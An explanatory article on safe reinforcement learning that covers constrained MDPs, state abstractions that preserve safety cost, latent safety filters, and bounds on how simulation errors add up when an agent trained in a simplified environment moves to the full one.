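# Learning safety in a simplified environment before exploring the real one

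## Why an agent would learn about danger in a simplified world first

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number called a reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Researchers have used the method to build controllers for drones and walking robots, and programs that play Go at a superhuman level. The method has a weakness in dangerous settings, because an agent that starts without knowing which situations are unsafe finds out by getting into them. Ray, Achiam and Amodei call this a natural consequence of learning by trial and error in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

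One way for an agent to learn about dangerous situations is to encounter them first where they can do no harm. Designers build a simplified world, called the reduced environment, that keeps the features that matter for safety. The agent makes its mistakes there, then applies what it has learned when it explores the full environment, the detailed world in which it must finally act. The full environment may be real or itself simulated. No single algorithm goes by the name of this method, which draws on the theory of grouping states, engineers' simplified physical models, and research on moving robot controllers out of simulation.

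An agent can make thousands of mistakes while it learns. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested eight algorithms, all designed to take safety into account, on a simulated robot hand learning to turn a pen to a target orientation. Each dropped pen counted as a failure. The algorithm with the fewest failures dropped the pen about 4,600 times during training, and the one with the most dropped it about 9,100 times. Dropping a simulated pen does no harm, but thousands of collisions would be unacceptable for a real car learning to avoid them.

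### States, policies and safety costs

The standard formal model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so a state has to contain everything that affects what happens next, a requirement that a simplified world may not meet.

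A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s,

where E is the average over chance events in the environment and in the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest J(π), which is this value averaged over the possible starting states.

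That formula has no separate term for danger. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens, but Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can tell beforehand how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Mani and colleagues saw the second outcome in Island Navigation, a grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. An agent penalised each time it entered the water learned to move back and forth between two or three cells near its start, which kept it dry but meant it did not reliably reach the goal.

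The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It keeps the reward and adds a safety cost c(s, a), a separate signal that records unsafe events, along with a limit d on its expected total:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_c(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ].

Suppose an agent on an island can reach its goal by two paths. The shore path gives a reward of 10 but carries a 10 per cent chance of slipping into the water, which ends the walk with no reward and a safety cost of 1. The inland path gives a reward of 6 with no risk. Without discounting, the expected reward is 9 on the shore and 6 inland, so an agent that considers only reward takes the shore. But if the limit d on expected safety cost is 0.05, always taking the shore exceeds it, with an expected safety cost of 0.1. The best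 permitted policy chooses between the paths at the start with equal probability, which gives an expected safety cost of exactly 0.05 and an expected reward of 7.5. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result, due to Altman, that a CMDP with finitely many states has an optimal policy that stays the same over time but may have to choose actions at random.

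The coin toss also shows how weak this kind of limit is. It bounds an average over many walks, so the agent still runs the full 10 per cent risk on about half of them. If even one violation is unacceptable, designers instead impose the condition at every step, for example by requiring a minimum distance between a car and any obstacle. Kushwaha and colleagues describe such hard constraints as challenging for learning, and engineers often leave them to a separate safety filter.

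### Safe after training and safe during training

The limit d applies to a single policy, but an agent tries many policies during training, most of them poor. It may break the limit many times before it reaches a final policy that respects it. Kushwaha and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as meeting the constraints during both training and deployment. In practice, meeting them during training is much harder. Mani and colleagues write that when the policy is a neural network, it is typically impossible to guarantee that the agent will never run an unsafe policy while learning a safe one.

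Ray and colleagues therefore measure the safety cost of the final policy separately from the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. When OpenAI announced their test environments, *Safety Gym*, in 2019, it illustrated the aim with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that better algorithms alone will make exploration safe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because some untested course of action might always bring more reward. The paper assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, it proves for the stronger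 of two versions of the guarantee that, with probability 1, every possible event either happens or passes permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

Practical agents have far weaker guarantees, so the theorem does not doom them. I think the diagnosis behind the theorem is more useful.

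Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes an ergodic environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. This assumption holds in a simulator that someone can reset, but not when an agent drives a real car, because it cannot undo a wreck.

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of open research problems that included safe exploration. They suggested that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore the real world more conservatively. They thought some real exploration would probably always be necessary, because a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. They left open how to update a policy safely when simulated experience is plentiful but imperfect and real experience is reliable but scarce.

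Simulation has since become the normal place to train. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning remains mainly confined to simulators because real data are limited and the consequences of bad actions are unacceptable. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that current simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and that policies trained this way have walked four-legged robots over difficult terrain and beaten human champions at drone racing. Ray and colleagues had expected problems involving people or very complex systems to push training into the real world, but robots, at least, are still usually trained in simulation.

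Some of these successes depend on real-world data more than their descriptions suggest. Robotics researchers call a transfer "zero-shot" when the policy runs on the real machine without further training there. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that developers may still have used real data to set the simulator's parameters, reconstruct scenes or choose which version of the policy to keep. A full account of the risk includes how any such data were collected.

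### The steps of the method

Put together from these strands, the method has five steps.

1. Project. The designer chooses a function φ, the projection, that sends each state s of the full environment to a state φ(s) of the reduced one. The simplest projections drop variables, such as the colour of the island's sand. Any grouping of full states into fewer abstract ones is a state abstraction, and engineers call a physical model that omits some state variables a reduced-order model. The safety cost has to make sense on the reduced states too, or the agent has no danger to learn about.
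2. Learn in the reduced environment. The agent explores freely, falls into the water, starts again, and ends with a policy π̄ for the reduced states.
3. Lift. The agent needs a policy that works on full states. The plainest choice is π(a|s) = π̄(a|φ(s)): look at the full state, ignore what φ ignores, and act as before. If the two worlds have different actions, something must translate between them, as the inner controller does for a quadrotor in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026). The agent can also carry back something other than a policy, such as a list of actions to block.
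4. Check. Engineers test the result before its first real action. In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a wheeled robot's policies learn in a crude simulation that runs faster than real time, and then face a detailed one that includes the robot's existing software.
5. Explore. The agent goes on learning in the full environment, with what it brought along to guide or restrain it. The transferred policy need not be good at the task for this to help. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) makes the case for transferring policies that explore well in simulation, since these may still collect useful data where a policy for the task itself would fail.

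Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, carried out the first four steps for a car that drives from dry asphalt onto ice. Their full environment was BeamNG.tech, a driving simulator with detailed physics that is too slow for large-scale training. They recorded eight hours of a person driving in it and fitted models that predict the car's next movement from its recent movements and the driver's commands. They described the car's state with six numbers: two for position, one for heading and three for how fast it moves and turns. They then trained the policy in a fast simulator built from these models, where hitting something or leaving the road ended the attempt with a penalty. Finally, they tested the policy in BeamNG.tech, without further training, on a track with patches of ice. They report that it transferred reliably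 from the simple simulator to the detailed one, but they did not test it on a physical car.

Gu and colleagues' work is an example of sim-to-sim transfer. Here the term means moving a policy from a simple simulator to a more detailed one, as *Achieving Stable High-Speed Locomotion for Humanoid Robots with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also defines it. Roboticists also use the term for testing a policy in a second simulator, which may be no more detailed than the first. In *Booster Lab* (2026), a humanoid robot's controller runs in the simulator MuJoCo and then in another, Webots, before it runs on the hardware. A policy that relies on the quirks of one physics engine is likely to perform poorly in another.

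An agent in a reduced environment learns offline in the sense that it learns away from the real system. This differs from offline reinforcement learning, which *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) defines as learning from a fixed dataset with no further interaction. A fixed dataset can come from the true environment, but it may contain no example of the action the agent is considering. In a reduced environment, the agent can try any action any number of times, but the environment's responses only approximate those of the real system.

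### What the reduction buys and what it can hide

An agent's mistakes do little harm in any simulator, but a detailed simulation can take orders of magnitude longer to run than the process it imitates, as *Transfer Learning for a Class of Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2024) points out. A simpler simulator runs faster and gives the agent fewer states to explore. For example, twenty yes-or-no variables make about a million possible states. Removing ten of them leaves 1,024, few enough for an agent to visit each one many times.

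A small model also makes it easier to prove that a policy is safe. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish between checking whether a policy picks an unsafe action in a given situation and checking whether it can ever reach an unsafe state over time. Tools for the first are mature. The second requires a model of the environment as well as the policy, and one common approach combines that model with a second structure that tracks whether the safety rule still holds. The combination can be exponentially larger than the original system, which makes formal proof intractable for long tasks or states with many variables. Existing methods therefore work on abstractions. If the reduced environment is a CMDP with a moderate number of states and known transition probabilities, engineers can find the best policy within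 the limit without trial and error. Kushwaha and colleagues show how to do this by writing the CMDP as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

Such a proof concerns the reduced environment. How much of it holds in the full one depends on the transfer gap, the difference between how a policy behaves where it learned and where it is used. Part of the gap arises because an agent seeking reward can score well by exploiting errors in the simulator, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe as potentially dangerous to the robot and to people nearby. Good results in simulation do not rule out a gap. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (2024) compared two robot soccer policies, one trained in a crude simulator and the other in a detailed one. Against a goalkeeper and a defender, the first scored in 62 of 100 simulated attempts and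 the second in 60. On physical robots, the first scored in 4 of 10 attempts and the second in 9. Ten attempts is a small sample, and missing a goal is not dangerous, but the simulated scores gave no indication of this difference.

A worse failure occurs when the projection removes the danger itself. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. An agent trained there cannot distinguish a road with an ambulance on it from the same road without one, so it drives on confidently when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator cannot help, because nothing there distinguishes the two cases. In the paper's terms, a simulator state is a blind spot if the agent's learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that map to it. A single unacceptable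 action therefore proves that a state is a blind spot, but a hundred acceptable ones do not rule it out, because the same action may be unacceptable in another real state that looks identical to the agent.

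## Which parts of the state can be dropped without losing safety

Merging states that have an ambulance on the road with states that don't is dangerous, but other mergers are harmless. For example, a delivery robot can ignore the colour of its parcels and still avoid the stairs. To tell dangerous mergers from harmless ones, a designer needs to know exactly what the reduced environment contains after several full states are merged into one.

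In symbols, the projection is a function φ: S → S̄, where S̄ is the set of reduced states. Its inverse, φ⁻¹(s̄), is the group of all full states that φ sends to s̄. If φ drops the colour of an island's sand, for example, then φ⁻¹(two steps from the water) contains one full state for each colour. The reduced environment needs its own transition rule, reward and safety cost, and the full states in a group may differ in all three. Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, take a weighted average. Each full state s has a weight w(s), the weights in each group add up to 1, and for every action a:

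P̄(s̄′|s̄, a) = Σ w(s) P(s′|s, a), summed over all s in φ⁻¹(s̄) and all s′ in φ⁻¹(s̄′)

r̄(s̄, a) = Σ w(s) r(s, a), summed over all s in φ⁻¹(s̄)

c̄(s̄, a) = Σ w(s) c(s, a), summed over all s in φ⁻¹(s̄)

The weights used to average merged states can hide a dangerous one. Suppose φ merges a state where stepping forward is harmless with one where it has a safety cost of 1. Equal weights give the merged state a cost of 0.5, which is wrong for both. If the designer instead weights each state by how often it appears in recorded data, and the dangerous one makes up 1 per cent of the records, the cost drops to 0.01. An agent with a cost limit of 0.05 would then step forward every time. Recorded frequencies also go out of date, because the time an agent spends in each state changes as its policy changes. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such a reduced model as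 inevitably wrong but potentially useful, and how wrong it is depends on which states the designer merges.

### Abstractions built to preserve reward

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts state abstractions into five types by what merged states must have in common. Most types refer to action values. The value of action a in state s under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and follows the policy afterwards.

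| What the abstraction preserves | What merged states must share | Is the best reduced policy also best in the full environment? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The reward of every action, and its probability of leading to each group | Yes |
| All action values | The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| Optimal action values | The value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
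| The best action and its value | Which action is best, and what it is worth | Yes |
| The best action only | Which action is best | Not always |

Any abstraction that meets the condition in one row also meets the conditions in the rows below it, so lower rows allow more merging and preserve less. Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* illustrates this with a small grid world whose state consists of a colour, a counter and two coordinates. An agent needs the coordinates and the colour to preserve the optimal action values, but only the coordinates to preserve the best action and its value. One coordinate is enough to preserve the best action alone, but planning with that coordinate produces a policy that is not optimal in the full grid.

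The abstractions in the lower rows can also disrupt trial-and-error learning. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates optimal action values from experience, reaches the best policy under any of the top three types. When the abstraction preserves only the best action and its value, the estimates may never settle unless the agent follows a fixed policy while it learns.

The last two types have a more serious defect for safety, because they preserve information about only the best action. Suppose driving forward is the best action at two spots in a corridor, and is worth 10 at both. Turning left brings the robot gently up against a wall at one spot but sends it down a flight of stairs at the other. Both types allow a designer to merge these spots. A robot that always drove forward would come to no harm, but a learning robot tries other actions too. Even after training, the best policy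 within a safety limit may use actions that are not the best for reward alone.

Preserving the value of every action would keep the two spots separate if falls were penalised. But a value combines reward and danger in one number, so different combinations can give the same value. On the island with two paths, the shore path has a 10 per cent risk of a slip. A penalty of 30 for each slip would lower that path's value from 9 to 6, the same as the safe inland path. Two starting points, one leading only to the shore path and the other only to the inland path, would then have equal values, and a designer could merge them. If the designer records danger as a separate safety cost, as in a CMDP, even the condition on the model does not cover it, because that condition applies only to reward and transitions.

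### A condition that preserves safety cost

Simão and colleagues replace reward with safety cost in the condition on the model. They call an abstraction cost-model-irrelevant if any two states s₁ and s₂ that it merges satisfy two equations, for every action a and every reduced state s̄′:

c(s₁, a) = c(s₂, a)

Σ P(s′|s₁, a) = Σ P(s′|s₂, a), with both sums over all s′ in φ⁻¹(s̄′)

Merged states have the same safety cost and the same probability of moving to each reduced state. The weights no longer matter, because any weighted average of equal numbers is that same number.

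Under this condition, every policy defined on the reduced states has the same expected safety cost in both environments. To prove it, take any such policy π̄ and lift it in the plain way, so that π(a|s) = π̄(a|φ(s)). Let Vₙ(s) be its expected safety cost over the next n steps in the full environment, and V̄ₙ(s̄) the same quantity in the reduced one. With no steps left, both are zero. Now suppose that Vₙ(s) = V̄ₙ(φ(s)) for every s. One step earlier,

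Vₙ₊₁(s) = Σₐ π̄(a|φ(s)) [ c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Vₙ(s′) ].

By the first equation, c(s, a) equals c̄(φ(s), a). In the inner sum, Vₙ(s′) equals V̄ₙ(s̄′) for every s′ in a group, so we can add the probabilities within each group. By the second equation, they add up to P̄(s̄′|φ(s), a). The right-hand side is then the formula for V̄ₙ₊₁(φ(s)), so the two costs are also equal for n + 1 steps, and by induction for any number of steps. With γ below 1 and bounded costs, the equality also holds for the infinite discounted sum. If the reduced environment has the matching distribution of starting states, J_c(π) equals J̄_c(π̄), so a policy that meets the limit d in one environment also meets it in the other.

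The same reasoning applies to whole histories as well as to averages. Under π̄, every sequence of reduced states, actions and safety costs has the same probability in both environments, so a policy with no chance of an unsafe event in the reduced environment has none in the full one. The result also holds for bad policies, so an agent can learn how dangerous a reckless policy is without trying it in the full environment.

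The proof does not cover policies that use the variables φ drops. For example, a robot might take a short cut past the stairs only when its parcel is red. It then runs a risk with a red parcel that it does not run with a blue one, even though φ merges the two situations. The reduced model is still useful, because the safety cost of such a policy depends only on how often it takes each action in each group of merged states. Simão and colleagues use this fact to keep an agent within its safety limit while it learns in the full environment.

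A projection can preserve safety costs while removing information the agent needs for its task. In an example from *AlwaysSafe*, the agent arrives in one of two states. In both, action a has a safety cost of 1 and action b has none. Only a earns a reward of 1 in one state, and only b does in the other. The variable that separates the two states has no effect on safety cost, so φ may drop it. Suppose the two states are equally likely and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. An agent that knows the variable can always take b where b earns the reward, and take a one time in five where a does, for an expected reward of 0.6. An agent that has only the reduced state has an expected reward of 0.5 whatever it does. This is one reason the agent must keep learning in the full environment.

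The reward version of the condition is much older and is called bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as bisimilar when every action gives the same immediate reward and the same probabilities of moving to each group. It traces the idea to lumpability, which Kemeny and Snell described in 1960 for Markov chains, random processes without actions. A chain is lumpable if it is still Markov after its states are grouped, meaning that the present group is enough to predict the next one. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), a survey, treats bisimulation and model-preserving abstraction as the same thing. Cost-model-irrelevance is bisimulation with the safety cost in place of the reward. A designer can also require merged states to match in both reward and safety cost, which also preserves the best policy for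 the task but usually allows less merging.

If the transition probabilities are known, a computer can find the groups. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that can start from any initial grouping. For safety, the initial grouping would put states together when each action has the same safety cost in all of them. The algorithm splits any group whose members differ in their probabilities of moving to some other group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. The result is the smallest reduced environment that refines the initial grouping and meets the condition. However, an agent that has not yet explored the full environment does not know its transition probabilities.

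### Tracing what the safety cost depends on

When the state is a list of variables, a designer who knows which variables influence which can find a suitable projection without knowing any probabilities. Simão and colleagues call a variable a parent of another if its present value affects the other's next value under at least one action. The designer starts with the variables that the safety cost depends on directly, adds their parents, then the parents of those, and continues until a round adds nothing new. The collected variables are the ancestors of the safety cost, and φ keeps them and drops the rest.

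This works because the ancestors' next values depend only on the ancestors' present values. If a dropped variable could influence an ancestor, it would be a parent of that ancestor, and the construction would have kept it. Two states that agree on all the ancestors therefore have the same safety cost and the same probabilities for the ancestors' next values, as the condition requires. The argument assumes that the variables' next values are independent of one another, given the present state and action.

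Consider a delivery robot in a building with a staircase. Its state consists of its position (400 possibilities), battery level (10), parcel colour (5) and destination (8), which makes 160,000 full states. The only unsafe event is falling down the stairs.

1. Whether the robot falls depends on its position, so position goes on the list.
2. The robot's next position depends on its present position and on its battery, because its wheels respond poorly when the charge is low. Battery level joins the list.
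3. The next battery level depends on the present level and on whether the robot is standing at its charger, which is a matter of position. Both variables are already on the list, so the construction stops.

The reduced environment has 400 × 10 = 4,000 states, each standing for 40 states in the full environment. Stopping after the first round would leave only 400 states, but the robot would then learn the wrong risk of falling down the stairs. Suppose that when it brakes at the top step, it slides over the edge 20 per cent of the time at the lowest battery level and never at the other nine. If the levels are weighted equally, the 400-state environment gives a 2 per cent risk at every level, which is a tenth of the true risk at the lowest level.

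The destination can be dropped because it affects where the robot drives only through the policy, which chooses the actions. Once the robot has chosen to move north, its destination has no effect on where it ends up. If one of the actions were to let an autopilot steer towards the destination, the next position would depend on the destination, which would become an ancestor. If parcels of different colours also had different weights, and a heavy load lengthened the braking distance, colour would become an ancestor too. Every variable would then be an ancestor, so the reduced environment would have all 160,000 states and φ would change nothing. If the safety cost depends only on the action, it has no ancestors, and a single reduced state is enough.

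The construction treats weak influences the same as strong ones and follows them over any number of steps, so in a machine whose parts all affect each other, it may keep the whole state. Ignoring weak influences gives a smaller environment, but its safety costs are then only approximately equal to those of the real one.

Simão and colleagues note that the method may not find the smallest projection, because it keeps or drops whole variables. For example, if the robot's 400 positions were split evenly between two identical floors with no lift between them, Dean and Givan's algorithm could merge each position with the matching one on the other floor and halve the number of states.

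Other shortcuts fail, even when they look harmless, because they merge states with different probabilities of reaching the dangerous group. Suppose that only the lowest battery level affects the wheels and that each move uses up one level. Merging levels 2 to 10 into "enough charge" would leave 800 states, but a robot at level 2 can be at level 1 after its next move, and a robot at level 10 cannot. The algorithm would therefore split off level 2, then level 3, and so on, until all ten levels were separate again wherever the robot could still reach the stairs.

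*Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations* (Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, 2021) gives an example of a variable that can be kept only together with another. In a standard test problem, a taxi picks up passengers on a grid with a few walls. The passenger and the destination do not affect how the taxi moves, so a projection can drop them. But it cannot keep the east–west coordinate and drop the north–south one, because a wall may block a move east in one row but not in the next.

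All of this requires someone to know the influences. Simão and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable because nobody should deploy a learning agent in a dangerous setting without thoroughly understanding what makes it dangerous. In their example, a robot arm can overheat, and the safety model only has to track how often the motor has run in the past hour. However, Ponnambalam (2023) observes in *Abstraction-Guided Modular Reinforcement Learning* that a designer can generally confirm that an abstract problem preserves the necessary information only after solving the full problem. The construction also cannot add a variable missing from the original list, such as ambulances, however many rounds it runs.

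### Learned abstractions

A robot that steers by camera starts with an image of thousands of pixels rather than a list of variables. In place of φ, researchers train a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent. They often train the encoder as part of a world model, which also includes a network that predicts the next latent from the current one and the action.

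One way to decide which images should have similar latents is to turn bisimulation into a distance. Exact bisimulation gives only a yes or no, while a distance measures how far two states are from being interchangeable. For a given policy, it has the form

D(s₁, s₂) = α |r(s₁) − r(s₂)| + β W(P(·|s₁), P(·|s₂)),

where r(s) is the expected reward in state s, P(·|s) is the distribution of the next state, and α and β are constants, with α above 0 and β at least 0 and below 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total effort needed to rearrange one distribution into the other, where moving probability from one state to another takes effort in proportion to D itself. The definition is circular, but it has a unique solution. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) gives the usual training target: adjust the encoder to make the squared difference between D(s₁, s₂)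 and the distance between the two latents as small as possible.

A related distance compares two states under every action instead of under a single policy. According to *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the optimal values of two states never differ by more than this distance. But the bound applies to reward, and an encoder trained only on reward may discard information that matters only for safety. To preserve that information, a designer would have to build the distance from the safety cost.

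Learned distances also fall short of the theory. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods that learn such distances on 370 configurations of simulated control tasks, with distractions such as random noise or a video playing behind the robot. An exact bisimulation distance would ignore the distractions completely. It is hard to compute, so all five methods approximate weaker distances tied to a policy, and these do not guarantee that the encoder filters out irrelevant detail. Encoders trained on the distance alone filtered out distractions less well than one trained to predict its own next latent. A standard normalisation step often made a large difference. On a task in which a robot finger turns a hinged object, adding this step to a method that uses no distance raised its score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000. These scores measured reward,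 and the study did not test safety.

Cost-model-irrelevance requires an encoder to satisfy two equations, one about transitions and one about safety cost. Training the encoder to predict its own next latent pushes it towards satisfying only the first. An encoder that gave every image the same latent would predict the next latent perfectly but be useless for safety.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a worst case for this. The system's state has two variables, x₁ and x₂, but the encoder keeps only x₁. The latent model predicts x₁ without error because its changes depend only on the control input. x₂ grows exponentially from any positive starting value, and the system becomes less safe as it grows. Suppose two runs start with x₁ = 0 and receive no control input, but x₂ starts at zero in the first and slightly above zero in the second. The first run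 stays safe forever, while the second becomes more dangerous without limit. Both produce identical latents and actions, so no monitor that relies on these can tell the runs apart. The ancestor construction would have kept x₂ because safety depends on it directly.

The same paper also identifies cases in which dropping a variable does limited harm. If the hidden variable settles down on its own, a guarantee about the latent carries over to the real system with a finite safety margin. If the hidden variable influences x₁, an observer can work out its value from how x₁ changes. For encoders that had learned to represent a cart balancing a pole, how much the true level of safety could vary among states with the same latent was a better indicator of which encoders allowed a useful guarantee than the latent model's prediction error, which did not indicate this.

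*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions under which a proof of safety for the latent model also applies to the real system, with a margin that grows with the model's prediction error. A latent counts as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it, and the prediction error must be bounded throughout the region where the system operates. In the system with the hidden x₂, every latent has some unsafe state that maps to it, so no latent counts as safe and the theorem gives no guarantee. With a camera and a neural network, both conditions are also hard to establish for every possible state, since engineers can check only the states in their data.

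Many practical systems therefore settle for a latent safety filter, which uses the latent to check a proposed action and replaces the action if it looks unsafe. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) notes that such methods assume the latent contains the features that matter for safety, and finds in experiments that policies can be unsafe when it does not. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes one such filter and acknowledges that it has no formal safety guarantees because it relies on learned latents and dynamics.

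*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) introduces a measure of how badly a latent mixes safe and unsafe situations. The paper groups recorded transitions with similar latents and similar actions into cells, and defines the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 150 of 1,000 safe transitions lie in such cells, the overlap is 15 per cent, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 15 per cent of the safe actions in the data to block all the unsafe ones.

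They used the overlap to compare three ways of giving an encoder information about safety, in a simulated task where a ball has to get past a block. The first leaves the world model unchanged and trains a classifier on its latents to recognise unsafe actions. The second adds safety labels to the world model's training. The third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter rejected the fewest safe actions and let the ball reach the most goals. This suggests that a designer should choose the projection for safety separately from the one for the task, much as the ancestor construction does. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model's encoder discarded, but it is still limited to what the camera recorded.

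The filters in this comparison have a weaker guarantee than cost-model-irrelevance provides. The researchers set each filter's threshold using unsafe examples held out of training, so that the filter accepts a new unsafe action with at most a chosen probability. This bound holds on average, and only if new unsafe actions come from the same distribution as the examples. An exploring agent can easily break that assumption, because each change in its policy may take it into situations that the examples do not cover.

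## What an imperfect simplification costs in safety

The exact condition for merging states rarely holds in a real machine, because two situations almost never have the same probabilities. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a minute change to one probability can separate two states that were equivalent. Requiring exact equality may leave nothing to merge, so in practice designers merge states that are nearly alike and accept some error. This makes the groups harder to choose. A computer can find exactly equivalent states efficiently, but the same paper proves that deciding whether two processes match within a given tolerance is NP-complete under three definitions that suit merging, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

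### How small errors add up over a task

Suppose the reduced environment gives slightly wrong probabilities for the next step. Let the one-step error Δ be the largest total variation distance, over all full states s and actions a, between the true distribution of the next reduced state φ(s′) and the reduced environment's distribution P̄(·|φ(s), a). Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose also that the reduced state shows whether an unsafe event has happened.

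To see what this error does over T steps, imagine running the two environments side by side under the same reduced policy, from matching states. While the states match, the policy has the same action probabilities in both, so both runs can take the same action. The two distributions of the next reduced state share at least 1 − Δ of their probability, so we can pair up the chance events to send both runs to the same reduced state with probability at least 1 − Δ. Matching runs therefore come apart at each step with probability at most Δ, and they still match after T steps with probability at least (1 − Δ)^T. As long as they match, either both have had an unsafe event or neither has. If p and p̄ are the probabilities of an unsafe event within T steps in the full and reduced environments, then

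|p − p̄| ≤ 1 − (1 − Δ)^T ≤ TΔ.

With Δ = 0.001 and T = 200, TΔ is 0.2, and the sharper expression in the middle gives 0.18. A policy that has accidents in 1 per cent of runs in the reduced environment might therefore have them in up to 19 per cent of runs in the full one. At 1,000 steps, TΔ reaches 1, and the bound is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. To keep TΔ at 0.01 over those steps, the designer would need a Δ of 0.00001. *RECREG* (2026), a method that uses a learned model to block unsafe actions, also requires the model's error per step to be at most the permitted total error divided by the number of steps.

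A better proof cannot remove this growth. Suppose a robot stays safe forever in the reduced environment but has a 0.001 chance of an accident at every step in the full one. After 200 steps, its probability of having had an accident is still 0 in the reduced environment but about 0.18 in the full one, and this gap is exactly the largest the sharper bound allows. Lobel and Parr (2024) use a similar two-state example in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* to prove that a similar bound on reward is the best possible.

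For most pairs of environments, though, the bound is far too pessimistic. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) notes that bounds of this type approach 1 exponentially fast as time passes, while the actual difference is usually much smaller. One reason is that a run adds no error after it ends, so if most runs end early, the expected number of steps can replace T. Steps on which the two environments agree add no error either. If the environments differ only beside the stairs, and the robot passes the stairs three times, the bound is 3Δ however long the delivery takes.

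### What bounds on reward leave out

Researchers more often bound the error in a policy's value than the error in its accident probability. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two environments differ by at most ε in reward and Δ in transitions at each step. The value of any policy on the reduced states then differs between them by at most

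ε/(1 − γ) + γΔ/(1 − γ)².

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to a discounted total. It is squared for transition errors because a wrong transition can affect every later step, while a wrong reward affects only its own. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100, and the lemma bounds the error at 9.9 when Δ = 0.001 and at 99 when Δ = 0.01. Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overestimates the error because it counts runs as diverging again after they have diverged. Their corrected bound for Δ = 0.01 is about 50. Nobody can tighten this bound further without extra assumptions, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from how developers train the simulator.

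The side-by-side argument also bounds the error in safety cost. If an accident has a cost of 1 and ends the run, the error in expected discounted cost is at most γΔ/(1 − γ(1 − Δ)), which is about 0.09 for γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.001. If the limit is 0.05, even a policy with no accidents in the reduced environment could exceed it in the full one.

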